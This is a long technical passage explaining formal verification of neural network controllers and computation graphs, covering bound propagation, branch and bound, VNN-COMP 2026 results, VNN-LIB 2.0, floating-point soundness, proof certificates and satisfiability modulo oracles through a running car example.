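Yet these definitions have not made it much easier to prove what a trained network does. George and colleagues still do this by calculating bounds on the neurons' values, layer by layer. On 30 verification problems for digit classifiers, the methods that Lean checks in full proved at most 6. An outside program reached 13, but its results count as proved only after Lean rechecks them. Precise arithmetic is also slow. One step in refining a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 20 minutes in Lean with an exact model of floating-point numbers.

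### Leaving the operators uninterpreted

Some parts of a network's formula obey useful laws, though these laws are not about cars or roads. Frameworks such as PyTorch represent a network as a computation graph, whose nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication, on arrays of numbers called tensors. A solver can treat each operator as an uninterpreted function with a few algebraic laws, and use these laws to prove that two graphs compute the same function.

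*TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) used this to make networks run faster. Its program generated all graphs with up to four operators, ran them on random inputs and looked for pairs with the same outputs. After removing redundant pairs, it had 743 candidate rules for replacing one piece of a graph with another. Matching outputs on random inputs don't prove that two graphs are equivalent, so Jia and colleagues wrote down 43 laws about the operators, and Z3 proved all 743 replacements from those laws.

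One replacement combines two multiplications that share the matrix x. It joins y and z side by side, multiplies once and splits the result:

```
law 1:   matmul(x, concat(y, z)) = concat(matmul(x, y), matmul(x, z))
law 2:   split0(concat(a, b)) = a

claim:   split0(matmul(x, concat(y, z))) = matmul(x, y)
```

Law 1 matches the multiplication inside the claim. By congruence, the left side of the claim equals split0(concat(matmul(x, y), matmul(x, z))), which law 2 reduces to matmul(x, y). A similar law gives the other half. The proof does not use the definition of matrix multiplication, and it holds for all matrices of suitable sizes, whatever their weights.

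The laws serve as contracts for the operators, and with a wrong law the solver could prove an incorrect replacement correct. Jia and colleagues therefore expanded each law into ordinary arithmetic and had Z3 check it for all tensors up to size 4 in each of four dimensions. They treated ReLU as an uninterpreted function in these checks. The checks found several mistakes in proposed laws but do not cover larger tensors.

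A missing law can only make the solver fail to prove something that is true. *Axon* (2026), which optimises tensor programs for particular hardware, leaves functions such as the exponential uninterpreted and gives the solver only minimal facts about them, such as exp(x) > 0. If the solver cannot prove that swapping two operations is safe, Axon keeps the original order. The program may then run more slowly than necessary, but its result is still correct.

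### Comparing a model with its distributed version

Since 2025, several groups have proved the equivalence of much larger graphs, which engineers use to train language models on many processors. No single processor has enough memory for such a model, so engineers divide its matrices among processors and add steps that combine the partial results. Suppose a model multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. If one processor holds the 1 and 3 and another holds the 2 and 4, they compute 3 and 8, and a communication step has to add the two results. If a programmer forgets this step, training can continue for weeks with wrong numbers and no error message.

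*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distributed graph gives the same result as the original model for every input. It expands the operators into real arithmetic on small tensors instead of leaving them uninterpreted, then proves that the result carries over to the full size. It verified the training plans of Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), taking up to half a day for the largest models.

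*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SMT solver is unnecessarily heavy for this task because large parts of the two graphs are identical. Their tool uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups equal terms into classes, as congruence closure does. Whenever a law matches a term, the tool adds the rewritten term to the same class. The two models are equivalent if their outputs end up in one class. The tool verified a 405-billion-parameter Llama model within minutes and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software.

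*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also uses rewriting, and its tool took between 10 and 245 seconds per model. The tool can raise a false alarm, for example if the distributed version performs operations in a different order, but it never accepts a version from which the original outputs cannot be reconstructed. Such tools depend on someone supplying the right laws. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses this by discovering new rewrite rules during verification.

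All these proofs compare one graph with another, much as Burch and Dill compared a pipelined processor with a simple one, but the car's contract compares the network's output with numbers. The operators' laws cannot establish the contract because those laws hold for every choice of weights. The controller that always returns 100 can have the same operators in the same order as a good one, so the same laws apply to both. Any proof of the contract therefore has to use the trained weights.

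## Checking the contract on the trained network

To prove contract(N), an engineer gives a neural network verifier the contract and the file with the trained weights. The verifier searches for an input that meets the precondition but makes the network break the postcondition. Like an SMT solver, it may find such a counterexample, show that there is none, or run out of time.

The car's hand-built controller with one extra neuron is small enough to follow the whole search by hand:

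```
h1 = max(0, y - 2x)
h2 = max(0, 2x - y)
h3 = max(0, x - 3)
output = h1 - h2 + k * h3
```

As before, x is the new sensor reading and y is the previous one, while *k* is a constant. The first two neurons together give y − 2x, which is exactly in the middle of the range the contract allows. The third neuron is a flaw of a kind that training can leave behind. Its output is zero until the new reading passes 3, then it weakens the correction that should bring the car back to the centre.

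The output therefore deviates from y − 2x by k · max(0, x − 3). The contract covers readings up to 3.25, so the largest deviation is k/4, which is 1.0 for k = 4 and 1.5 for k = 6. The contract requires a deviation below 1.25, so only the network with k = 4 meets it.

This calculation was easy only because h1 and h2 combine so neatly. A verifier needs a method that works for any weights.

### Bounding each neuron

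The verifier begins with the ranges of the inputs and works forward through the network, calculating for each neuron a range that contains all its possible values. For k = 4 and readings between −3.25 and 3.25, it gets:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| y − 2x | −9.75 | 9.75 |
| x − 3 | −6.25 | 0.25 |
| h1 | 0 | 9.75 |
| h2 | 0 | 9.75 |
| h3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| output | −9.75 | 10.75 |
| deviation (output + 2x − y) | −19.5 | 20.5 |

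The range in the last row is correct but far too wide to prove the contract, because the calculation combines extreme values of h1, h2 and 2x − y that can't all occur for the same input.

Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear formulas instead of fixed numbers. If z is between −9.75 and 9.75, then max(0, z) is never below z/2 and never above z/2 + 4.875. With z = y − 2x, this gives:

```
h1 is between   z/2   and   z/2 + 4.875
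h2 is between  -z/2   and  -z/2 + 4.875
h1 - h2 is between  z - 4.875  and  z + 4.875
```

The deviation is h1 − h2 − z + 4·h3, so z cancels, and the range shrinks to between −4.875 and 5.875. The lower line for max(0, z) could have had any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0 instead of 1/2, the upper bound on the deviation would have been 10.75. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

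### Splitting into cases

A range from −4.875 to 5.875 still doesn't prove the contract. The verifier therefore picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron's weighted sum is positive. In each case the neuron is linear, so the bounds get tighter.

```
y - 2x > 0:     h1 = y - 2x,  h2 = 0        deviation = 4 * h3
y - 2x <= 0:    h1 = 0,       h2 = 2x - y   deviation = 4 * h3
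```

Since h3 is between 0 and 0.25, the deviation is between 0 and 1 in both cases, and the contract holds. Each of the three neurons can be zero or positive, which gives eight combinations, but the verifier needed only two cases. It discards, or prunes, a case as soon as the bounds prove that the contract holds there, and each pruned case can cover a very large number of combinations. The whole procedure is called branch and bound.

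With k = 6, the same two cases allow deviations up to 1.5, so the verifier also splits on h3. If x ≤ 3, the deviation is zero. If x > 3, it is 6(x − 3), which reaches 1.25 at a reading of about 3.21. The verifier can then return the counterexample x = 3.25 and y = 3, where the network outputs −2 but the contract requires an output between −4.75 and −2.25. The engineer can confirm the violation by running the network once on this input.

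Some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the neurons, which works well when there are few inputs. NeuralSAT works like an SMT solver, using a SAT solver to propose which neurons are positive. Most tools first look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs, because finding one ends the search.

### A safe car that fails its contract

The network with k = 6 breaks the contract, but the car it steers never leaves the road. The induction from the system proof still works with the network's actual deviation *d* in place of the contract's limit. Suppose the invariant holds before a step.

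1. The new position p' is below 3, as before, because this part of the proof doesn't depend on the controller.
2. The new reading is s' = p' + e', so s' − 3 is less than the sensor error e'. If the deviation d = 6(s' − 3) is positive, it is therefore less than 6e'.
3. The new sum p' + v' + w' equals −2e' + e + d. If d is positive, this is less than 4e' + e, which is at most 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.
4. If d is zero, the sum is −2e' + e, which is at most 0.75 in size. Since d is never negative, the sum never falls below −0.75.

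The invariant needs the sum to stay below 2 in size, so it holds again after the step.

This network fails the contract because the contract allows for the worst sensor error at every reading. If the car is less than 3 units from the centre and the reading is just below 3.25, the sensor must be reading almost 0.25 too high. An error in that direction reduces the sum, which leaves the controller more room to deviate.

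A car that starts in the middle of the road with no wind never produces such a reading. As long as h3 is zero, the sum stays within 0.75, so the position stays within 1.75 and the reading within 2. The third neuron therefore never becomes positive, and the car drives exactly as it would with the original hand-built controller, whatever the value of *k*.

So a counterexample to the contract shows only that the proof doesn't cover this network. The engineer can retrain the network or look for a weaker contract that still implies safety. In this example, the upper limit on the deviation could rise from 1.25 to 2s' − 4.25 for new readings above 2.75. The new limit is less than 2e' + 1.75, so the sum is still less than −2e' + 0.25 + 2e' + 1.75 = 2. The network with k = 6 meets the weaker contract, since its deviation at a reading of 3.25 is 1.5, below the new limit of 2.25.

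### Why some networks are hard to verify

Deciding whether a network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete, even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. To see why, one can build a ReLU network out of any such formula. The inputs a, b, c and so on are numbers between 0 and 1, and the network adds up terms of two kinds:

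```
for the clause "a or not b or c":   max(0, b - a - c)
for each variable, such as a:       max(0, a) - max(0, 2a - 1)
```

When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the first term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The second term is 0 only if a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. No term is negative, so the network outputs 0 for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output is always positive could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP, and no known method can do that.

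The result concerns the worst case, and the number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how hard a particular network is to check. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs, the range they cover and the margin by which the contract holds.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters.

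The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT third with 79%. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The best tools all run both bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

Results on individual benchmarks show how little the size of a network says by itself:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
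|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first verified the networks' ten properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

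Image properties usually cover only small changes to one picture, and some VGG16 instances change a single pixel. The car's contract instead covers the controller's whole operating range. The closest benchmark is cersyve, whose networks certify the safety of control systems with two to six state variables. The property has to hold over a whole bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 instances, though the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

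One harder benchmark uses image classifiers that their developers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 properties of these networks within 1,000 seconds each. The benchmark deliberately includes many of these cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances.

### Wrong answers in the competition

Tools lose 150 points for an incorrect result and gain 10 for a correct one, but eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result. Incorrect results include wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 incorrect results, partly because of a last-minute bug in its code for writing counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

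These counts probably miss some errors. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers notice only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than any other tool proved. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most instances that have one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal errors of this kind. The results therefore don't show whether ACT's method is much better on these networks or wrong about some of them.

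Two other benchmarks address the problem by construction. One turns Boolean formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the example above. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect result on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT gave eight.

### Naming a network in VNN-LIB 2.0

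Verifiers need a common language for contracts, like SMT-LIB for SMT solvers. The first version of that language, VNN-LIB, could not express the car's contract directly because it did not allow linear conditions that combine inputs and outputs. One benchmark, in which an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway, avoided this limit with an added connection that copied the network's inputs to its outputs.

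Version 2.0 removes this limit. Its developers released it in December 2025 through the mailing list *vnn-list*, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its theory. Apart from a line for the version number, the query for the car is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -3.25) (<= X[0] 3.25)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -3.25) (<= X[1] 3.25)))
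(assert (or (>= (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0]) (- X[1]))  1.25)
            (<= (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0]) (- X[1])) -1.25)))
```

X[0] is the new reading, X[1] the previous one and Y[0] the output. The first two assertions state the precondition, and the last states that the postcondition fails. An "unsat" result therefore means the network meets the contract. The readings in the query are in metres, so the model file has to include the code that rescales them.

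The declaration of *f* looks almost the same as the declaration of an uninterpreted function. It gives a name and the types of the inputs and outputs, and contains no layers or weights. The difference is that the engineer passes a second file to the verifier, usually in the ONNX format, and this file determines which function *f* is. The two languages therefore ask different questions:

```
SMT-LIB:   Is there a function f, and are there inputs,
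           for which all the assertions are true?
VNN-LIB:   For the f in the model file, are there inputs
           for which all the assertions are true?
```

If an SMT solver received the VNN-LIB query with *f* as an uninterpreted function, it would immediately answer "sat", because some function breaks the contract. The system proof and the contract check also use the contract in opposite ways:

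| | System proof | Contract check |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of *f* | any function | the network in the model file |
| The query asserts | the contract, and that the system fails | the precondition, and that the postcondition fails |
| "Unsat" means | every *f* that meets the contract is safe | this network meets the contract |

Roy and colleagues deliberately kept the declaration separate from the model so that an engineer who retrains or re-exports the network can use the same query with the new file.

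A declaration describes only one application of the network. For a contract that compares two calls, such as monotonicity, the engineer declares a second network and marks it "equal-to" the first. Both declarations must refer to the same model file, so equal inputs give equal outputs, as congruence requires. Another label, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as the versions before and after retraining. Both labels let the verifier reuse bounds from one network for the other.

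The 2026 competition included such queries, and four tools each found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The new version also allows variables to be multiplied together. Teuber and colleagues had to build their own verifier for the non-linear conditions in their cruise-control contract, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of a non-linear cruise-control benchmark.

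Because ONNX has no formal definition, Roy and colleagues could not directly define what a model file means. They instead listed what any model format must provide, including a mathematical function for each model, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A query is still not completely defined until someone defines ONNX's operators. A working group has been developing a formal definition for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

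### Real numbers and machine numbers

The word "real" in the car's query lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the car's computer uses floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues included this type because many verifiers work this way, and they wanted engineers to choose the approximation explicitly. An engineer can instead write "float32" to check the network as a computer runs it in single precision.

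Floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives 1 in both precisions. The order in a deployed network can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

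Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the exact real-valued output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that such bounds can still miss the output of the deployed network. To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of additions. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. The researchers tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on four kinds of such networks. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds.

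An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain anything like this by accident, and its rounding errors are usually tiny. The engineer can allow for them by checking a slightly stricter contract. If the car's network deviates by less than 1.24 in real arithmetic, the deployed version can differ from it by up to 0.01 and still meet the original contract. But someone has to prove that the difference never exceeds 0.01. If the network comes from a supplier the engineer doesn't trust, the fact that rounding errors are typically small is no evidence of this, because Szász and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily large.

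They find that the usual methods do work in one situation. If the deployed computer always performs the operations in the same order, and the verifier calculates its bounds in that order with the same precision and rounding, the bounds contain the deployed output. When the order varies, the verifier would have to find the worst order, which they suspect is also NP-hard.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. General software verifiers can do this in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks, and none correctly proved more than 76 properties. Most runs ended without an answer, and some verifiers gave wrong answers.

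Because machine arithmetic differs from real arithmetic, it is also hard to judge a counterexample close to the contract's limit. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed breaking the postcondition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had claimed the opposite. On the non-linear cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. Tools with opposite answers therefore both received full points for at least one network and contract.

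An earlier paper, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018), verifies a car that uses a neural network to follow a path. It explicitly assumes, rather than checks, that the deployed weights and functions are the same as those in the solver's query.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

Verifiers are also large programs with bugs. An engineer can easily detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsat" answer comes with no input to test. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, which is a proof of the "unsat" result that a much smaller program can check.

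*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes the first method for verifiers that split cases and solve linear constraints. The certificate is a tree with the same shape as the verifier's search. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers that show why no counterexample exists in that case. For the car with k = 4, the leaf for the case y − 2x > 0 and an output that is too high looks like this:

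```
times 1:   h1 - h2 + 4*h3 + 2x - y >= 1.25     the contract fails
times 1:   h1 = y - 2x                         this case
times 1:   h2 = 0                              this case
times 4:   h3 <= 0.25                          bound on the neuron
result:    1.25 <= 1                           impossible
```

The checker multiplies each line by its number, adds up the results and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every contradictory list of linear conditions. The complete certificate for the car has four leaves, because the output can be too high or too low in each of the two cases.

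If rounding errors made the verifier wrongly discard a case, the multipliers for that leaf would not produce a contradiction, and the checker would reject the certificate. The checker must be reliable too, but the one that originally came with the verifier Marabou was written in C++ and also used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra and formally proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions throughout, so the engineer doesn't need to trust the solver's arithmetic.

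However, certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that their size depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This may be unavoidable in the worst case, because if every correct contract had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. In practice, many certificates contain unnecessary steps, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes, reducing the average size by 37% to 82%, depending on the method and the benchmark. Checking a single leaf is still fast. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them.

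VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for "unsat" answers, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. An engineer who uses a verifier that doesn't produce them has to trust its code.

The SMT solver that proves the other half of the argument needs the same scrutiny. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors that made Z3 and several other solvers wrongly answer "unsat", and errors in three existing proof checkers. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to produce certificates, and had them write two formally verified programs to check those certificates. The certificates list the equalities behind each use of congruence, the multipliers for linear arithmetic and the instances of each quantified assumption. A proof of the car's induction query needs these kinds of step.

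A certificate for a network protects against errors in the verifier, but it proves the contract only for the function that its constraints describe. If those constraints use real arithmetic, a network like those Szász and colleagues built could have a valid certificate and still behave differently from that function in the car.

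## Refining the abstraction by running the network

When a solver returns a counterexample for a system with an uninterpreted *f*, the engineer can quickly test whether it applies to the trained network. The counterexample includes a table of inputs to *f* and their assigned outputs, and the engineer can run the network on those inputs. If the outputs differ, the counterexample doesn't apply to this network, and the engineer can add the true output to the query as a fact and run the solver again.

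Take the earlier query, without a contract, about whether the car can be off the road after two steps. All quantities start at zero, so the equations reduce to one formula in the wind shifts d1 and d2 and the first sensor error e1:

```
position after two steps = 2*d1 + d2 + f(d1 + e1, 0)
off the road if this is above 3 or below -3
```

The solver's counterexample had no wind or sensor error and required f(0, 0) = 100. The hand-built controller computes y − 2x, so it returns 0 for these readings. Once the engineer adds the constraint f(0, 0) = 0, the solver can't return the same counterexample.

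Refining the abstraction by running the network is a case of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a tool starts from a simplified system and adds detail only where a spurious counterexample shows it is missing. Engineers had already refined uninterpreted functions this way, but their methods needed the component's full definition. The method in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) only requires being able to run the component.

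### Satisfiability modulo oracles

An oracle is a program that the solver can run on chosen inputs without seeing its code. For the car, the oracle is the trained network. With A for the list of recorded facts, the algorithm is:

```
1   A = empty list
2   repeat:
3      ask an SMT solver for a model of the query and A
4      if there is none: return "unsat" and A
5      put the model's values for everything but f into the query
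6      while the query contains a call f(c) with known inputs c:
7         if A has no fact about f(c):
8            run the network on c to get d; add f(c) = d to A
9         replace f(c) with d and simplify the query
10     if the query is now "true": return "sat", A and the values
```

In line 3, *f* is an ordinary uninterpreted function that must agree with the recorded facts. Line 5 keeps the wind and the sensor errors from the model but drops its table for *f*, and lines 6 to 9 use the real network instead. Calls can be nested, because on a longer drive the second reading depends on the first output. The loop evaluates the innermost call first, whose inputs are known numbers, and uses the result to compute the inputs of the next call. If the query defines the later positions and velocities by formulas, the loop simulates the car with its real controller in the wind from the model.

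If the simulated car leaves the road, the query becomes "true" and line 10 returns a real counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm goes back to line 3 with at least one new fact.

An ordinary SMT solver answers "sat" if any function at all makes the query true, which is why it accepts a controller that returns 100. Polgreen and colleagues define the two answers differently. With x for all the unknowns other than *f*:

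```
unsat:   no x, with any f that agrees with A, makes the query true
sat:     some x makes the query true for every f that agrees with A
```

"Unsat" is defined with *f* uninterpreted, while "sat" must hold for every function that agrees with A. The real network always agrees with A, so either answer also holds for it.

Often neither condition holds yet, and the algorithm needs more facts. In the car example, A starts empty. The algorithm cannot answer "unsat", because a controller that returns 100 takes the car off the road. It cannot answer "sat" either, because for any wind and sensor error, some function returns an output that brings the car back to the centre.

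Polgreen and colleagues prove two theorems about the algorithm:

- **Correctness.** Whenever the algorithm returns "unsat" or "sat", the answer is right according to the definition above. For "unsat" this follows directly from line 4. For "sat", the final check used only recorded outputs, so every other function with the same outputs for those inputs also makes the query true.
- **Termination.** The algorithm always stops if the background theory is decidable and *f* has only finitely many possible inputs. Each unsuccessful round records the output for at least one new input, so the inputs eventually run out and A becomes a complete lookup table.

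The whole-number version of the crosswind program meets both conditions for termination because its controller has only nine possible inputs. For any fixed number of steps, the algorithm would therefore reach an answer after running the controller at most nine times.

Both theorems require the oracle to always give the same output for the same input. Polgreen and colleagues also define a more general problem, in which an oracle can return other formulas as facts. Such facts could contradict each other, in which case the same problem would count as both satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Equations of the form f(c) = d can't contradict each other if they come from a deterministic program.

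### Why the algorithm never finishes on the car

The modern car's readings are real numbers, so the termination theorem doesn't apply. Without any wind, the first rounds of the two-step query might look like this:

| Round | Sensor error e1 | Output the solver assumes | Network's output | Real position after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
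| 3 | 0.02 | 100 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

With the hand-built controller, the position after two steps is d2 − 2e1, which is never more than 1.5 from the centre line. The right answer is therefore "unsat", but the algorithm never reaches it. Each round records the output for only one reading, and between any two recorded readings there are infinitely many others for which the solver can still assume an output of 100. The algorithm never returns "sat" either, because the simulated car always stays on the road. Polgreen and colleagues point out that the algorithm may also run forever when the inputs are whole numbers of any size.

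On a computer, the readings can take only finitely many values, so the algorithm would stop in principle. But there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ pairs of single-precision readings between −3.25 and 3.25. At a million runs per second, trying them all would take almost 150,000 years.

For a system like the car, the algorithm is therefore a way of testing. The solver chooses which drives to try and may find a crash, but it can't prove that no crash is possible.

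### What the prototype solved

Polgreen and colleagues built a prototype called Delphi and compared it with CVC4, a leading SMT solver, which received the same problems written out as formulas. Each problem had a ten-minute time limit.

| Problems | Delphi with oracles | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Stable controllers | 104 of 112 | 16 of 112 |
| Controllers that also stay within safe limits | 31 of 112 | 0 of 112 |
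| Image transformations | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Programs from examples | 148 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

(The paper's detailed list gives solving times for ten of the mathematics problems, one more than its summary.)

None of these problems contained a neural network. One of the mathematics problems asks for three prime numbers whose product is 76. Writing "is prime" as a formula requires a recursive definition, and CVC4 could not solve the problem. Delphi used a separate program to test for primes and found a solution in less than a second. This works well because 76 has only six positive divisors, so there are few numbers to test. The car's query, however, leaves a whole interval of possible readings.

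The stability problems also differ from the car example in that Delphi has to find the controller. It proposes one, and the oracle uses a numerical library to check whether the controlled system is stable. Without the oracle, the solver would have to find the roots of a polynomial. The result of 104 against 16 is good evidence for moving difficult arithmetic out of the solver, but it isn't evidence that recording outputs can prove anything about a trained controller.

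CVC4's successor, cvc5, now has a command for oracles. An engineer could declare the car's network like this, where *run_controller* is a program that runs it:

```
(declare-oracle-fun f (Real Real) Real run_controller)
```

The solver's documentation (docs.rs, *declare_oracle_fun*) uses "sat" in the same sense as Polgreen and colleagues, with *f* ranging over all functions. It also warns that the feature is experimental and may change.

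### Facts that cover a region

A fact about a whole range of inputs excludes far more than a single output does. A neural network verifier can supply such facts by bounding the network's output over the range, as in the previous section. The SMT solver then treats the output as an unknown number within these bounds. For the car's two-step query, this gives:

| First reading | Output of f | Position after two steps |
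|---|---|---|
| −1.25 to 1.25 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −5.5 to 5.5 |
| 0 to 1.25 | −2.5 to 0 | −4 to 3 |
| 0 to 0.625 | −1.25 to 0 | −2.75 to 2.75 |
| 0.625 to 1.25 | −2.5 to −1.25 | −2.75 to 1.75 |

The first two rows don't prove that the car stays on the road, but the last two do for all positive readings. The negative readings are a mirror image, so four regions are enough to answer the query, which no finite number of single outputs could do. This works because the real car stays within 1.5 of the centre line, so the bounds on its position can be off by more than a unit and still prove the claim.

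A fact that relates the output to the input can be even stronger. With the car's contract, the output for a reading x and a previous reading of 0 is within 1.25 of −2x. The position after two steps is then d2 − 2e1 plus a deviation of less than 1.25, so its absolute value is less than 2.75. This single fact covers all the readings, but someone has to think of −2x first, whereas a program can halve a range automatically.

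Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automated the splitting. The engineer supplies a candidate invariant, and the algorithm checks whether every step preserves it. It begins with a single region that contains all the states in the invariant:

1. The network verifier AutoLiRPA bounds the controller's outputs over the region.
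2. Z3 checks whether every step from the region with an output within these bounds stays inside the invariant. If so, the region is finished.
3. If every such step leaves the invariant, the candidate is wrong and the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the region along each dimension and repeats the process for each piece.

When all regions are finished, the invariant holds for any number of steps. The regions and their output bounds act as an automatically generated contract. Zhou and Tripakis show that output bounds alone can be too weak. In their example, a network must reset a counter to 0 after it reaches 3. The network can output either "reset" or "continue", so a bound that allows both doesn't exclude a network that continues at 3.

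They tested the method on an object that a network steers through a two-dimensional maze. In one version the object moved exactly as intended, and in the other each move could be up to 50% shorter. For each version they trained nine networks, with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. Z3 alone, with the network's formula written into the query, took at least 40 seconds for the smallest networks and more than an hour for every network with 64 or more neurons per layer. The splitting method took between 0.4 and 5.3 seconds in all 18 cases. It proved the invariant in 17 of them and showed that the candidate was wrong in the other. The largest network needed 38 splits when moves were exact and 102 when they could be shorter.

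Zhou and Tripakis note that the algorithm could keep splitting regions forever, although this never happened in their tests. A large number of inputs is a more serious obstacle. Halving a region along each dimension produces 4 pieces for the maze's two inputs, but 16,384 for a network with 14 inputs.

Facts about regions also require more trust than single outputs, because a bound is only as reliable as the verifier or its certificate. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a certificate often needs separate proofs for bounds the verifier derived from activation functions, because the multipliers for linear constraints don't generally cover them.

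Verifiers also learn general facts during search. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that, like an SMT solver, records a clause whenever it finds an impossible combination of neuron states, such as h1 and h2 both being positive in the hand-built controller. Neurons don't appear in the system query, so such a clause would be useful there only if it led to a statement about the network's inputs and outputs.

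### Passing regions between the program and the network

The methods so far need someone to choose the starting regions or invariant. If a program calls the network, the program's code can help with this choice because it limits which inputs the network can receive.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses this approach to look for failures in an automatic braking system. One tool analyses the car twice, once with an imaginary image classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Comparing the results shows in which situations the classifier's mistakes could matter. A second tool searches only those situations for images that the real classifier gets wrong, and the first tool then checks whether such a mistake leads to a collision. The tools keep exchanging results until they find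 a collision or run out of time. Because the second tool only takes samples, the method can't prove that the car is safe.

In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) obtain proofs by passing sets of values back and forth between a program analyser and a network analyser. They use abstract interpretation, which calculates, for each point in a program, a set containing all the values a variable can have there. When their program analyser, Crab, reaches a call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to the network analyser, which returns a set containing all possible outputs. Crab then continues with that set. The outputs affect where the vehicle goes next and therefore which inputs the network receives later, so Crab repeats the analysis of the program's main loop until the sets stop changing.

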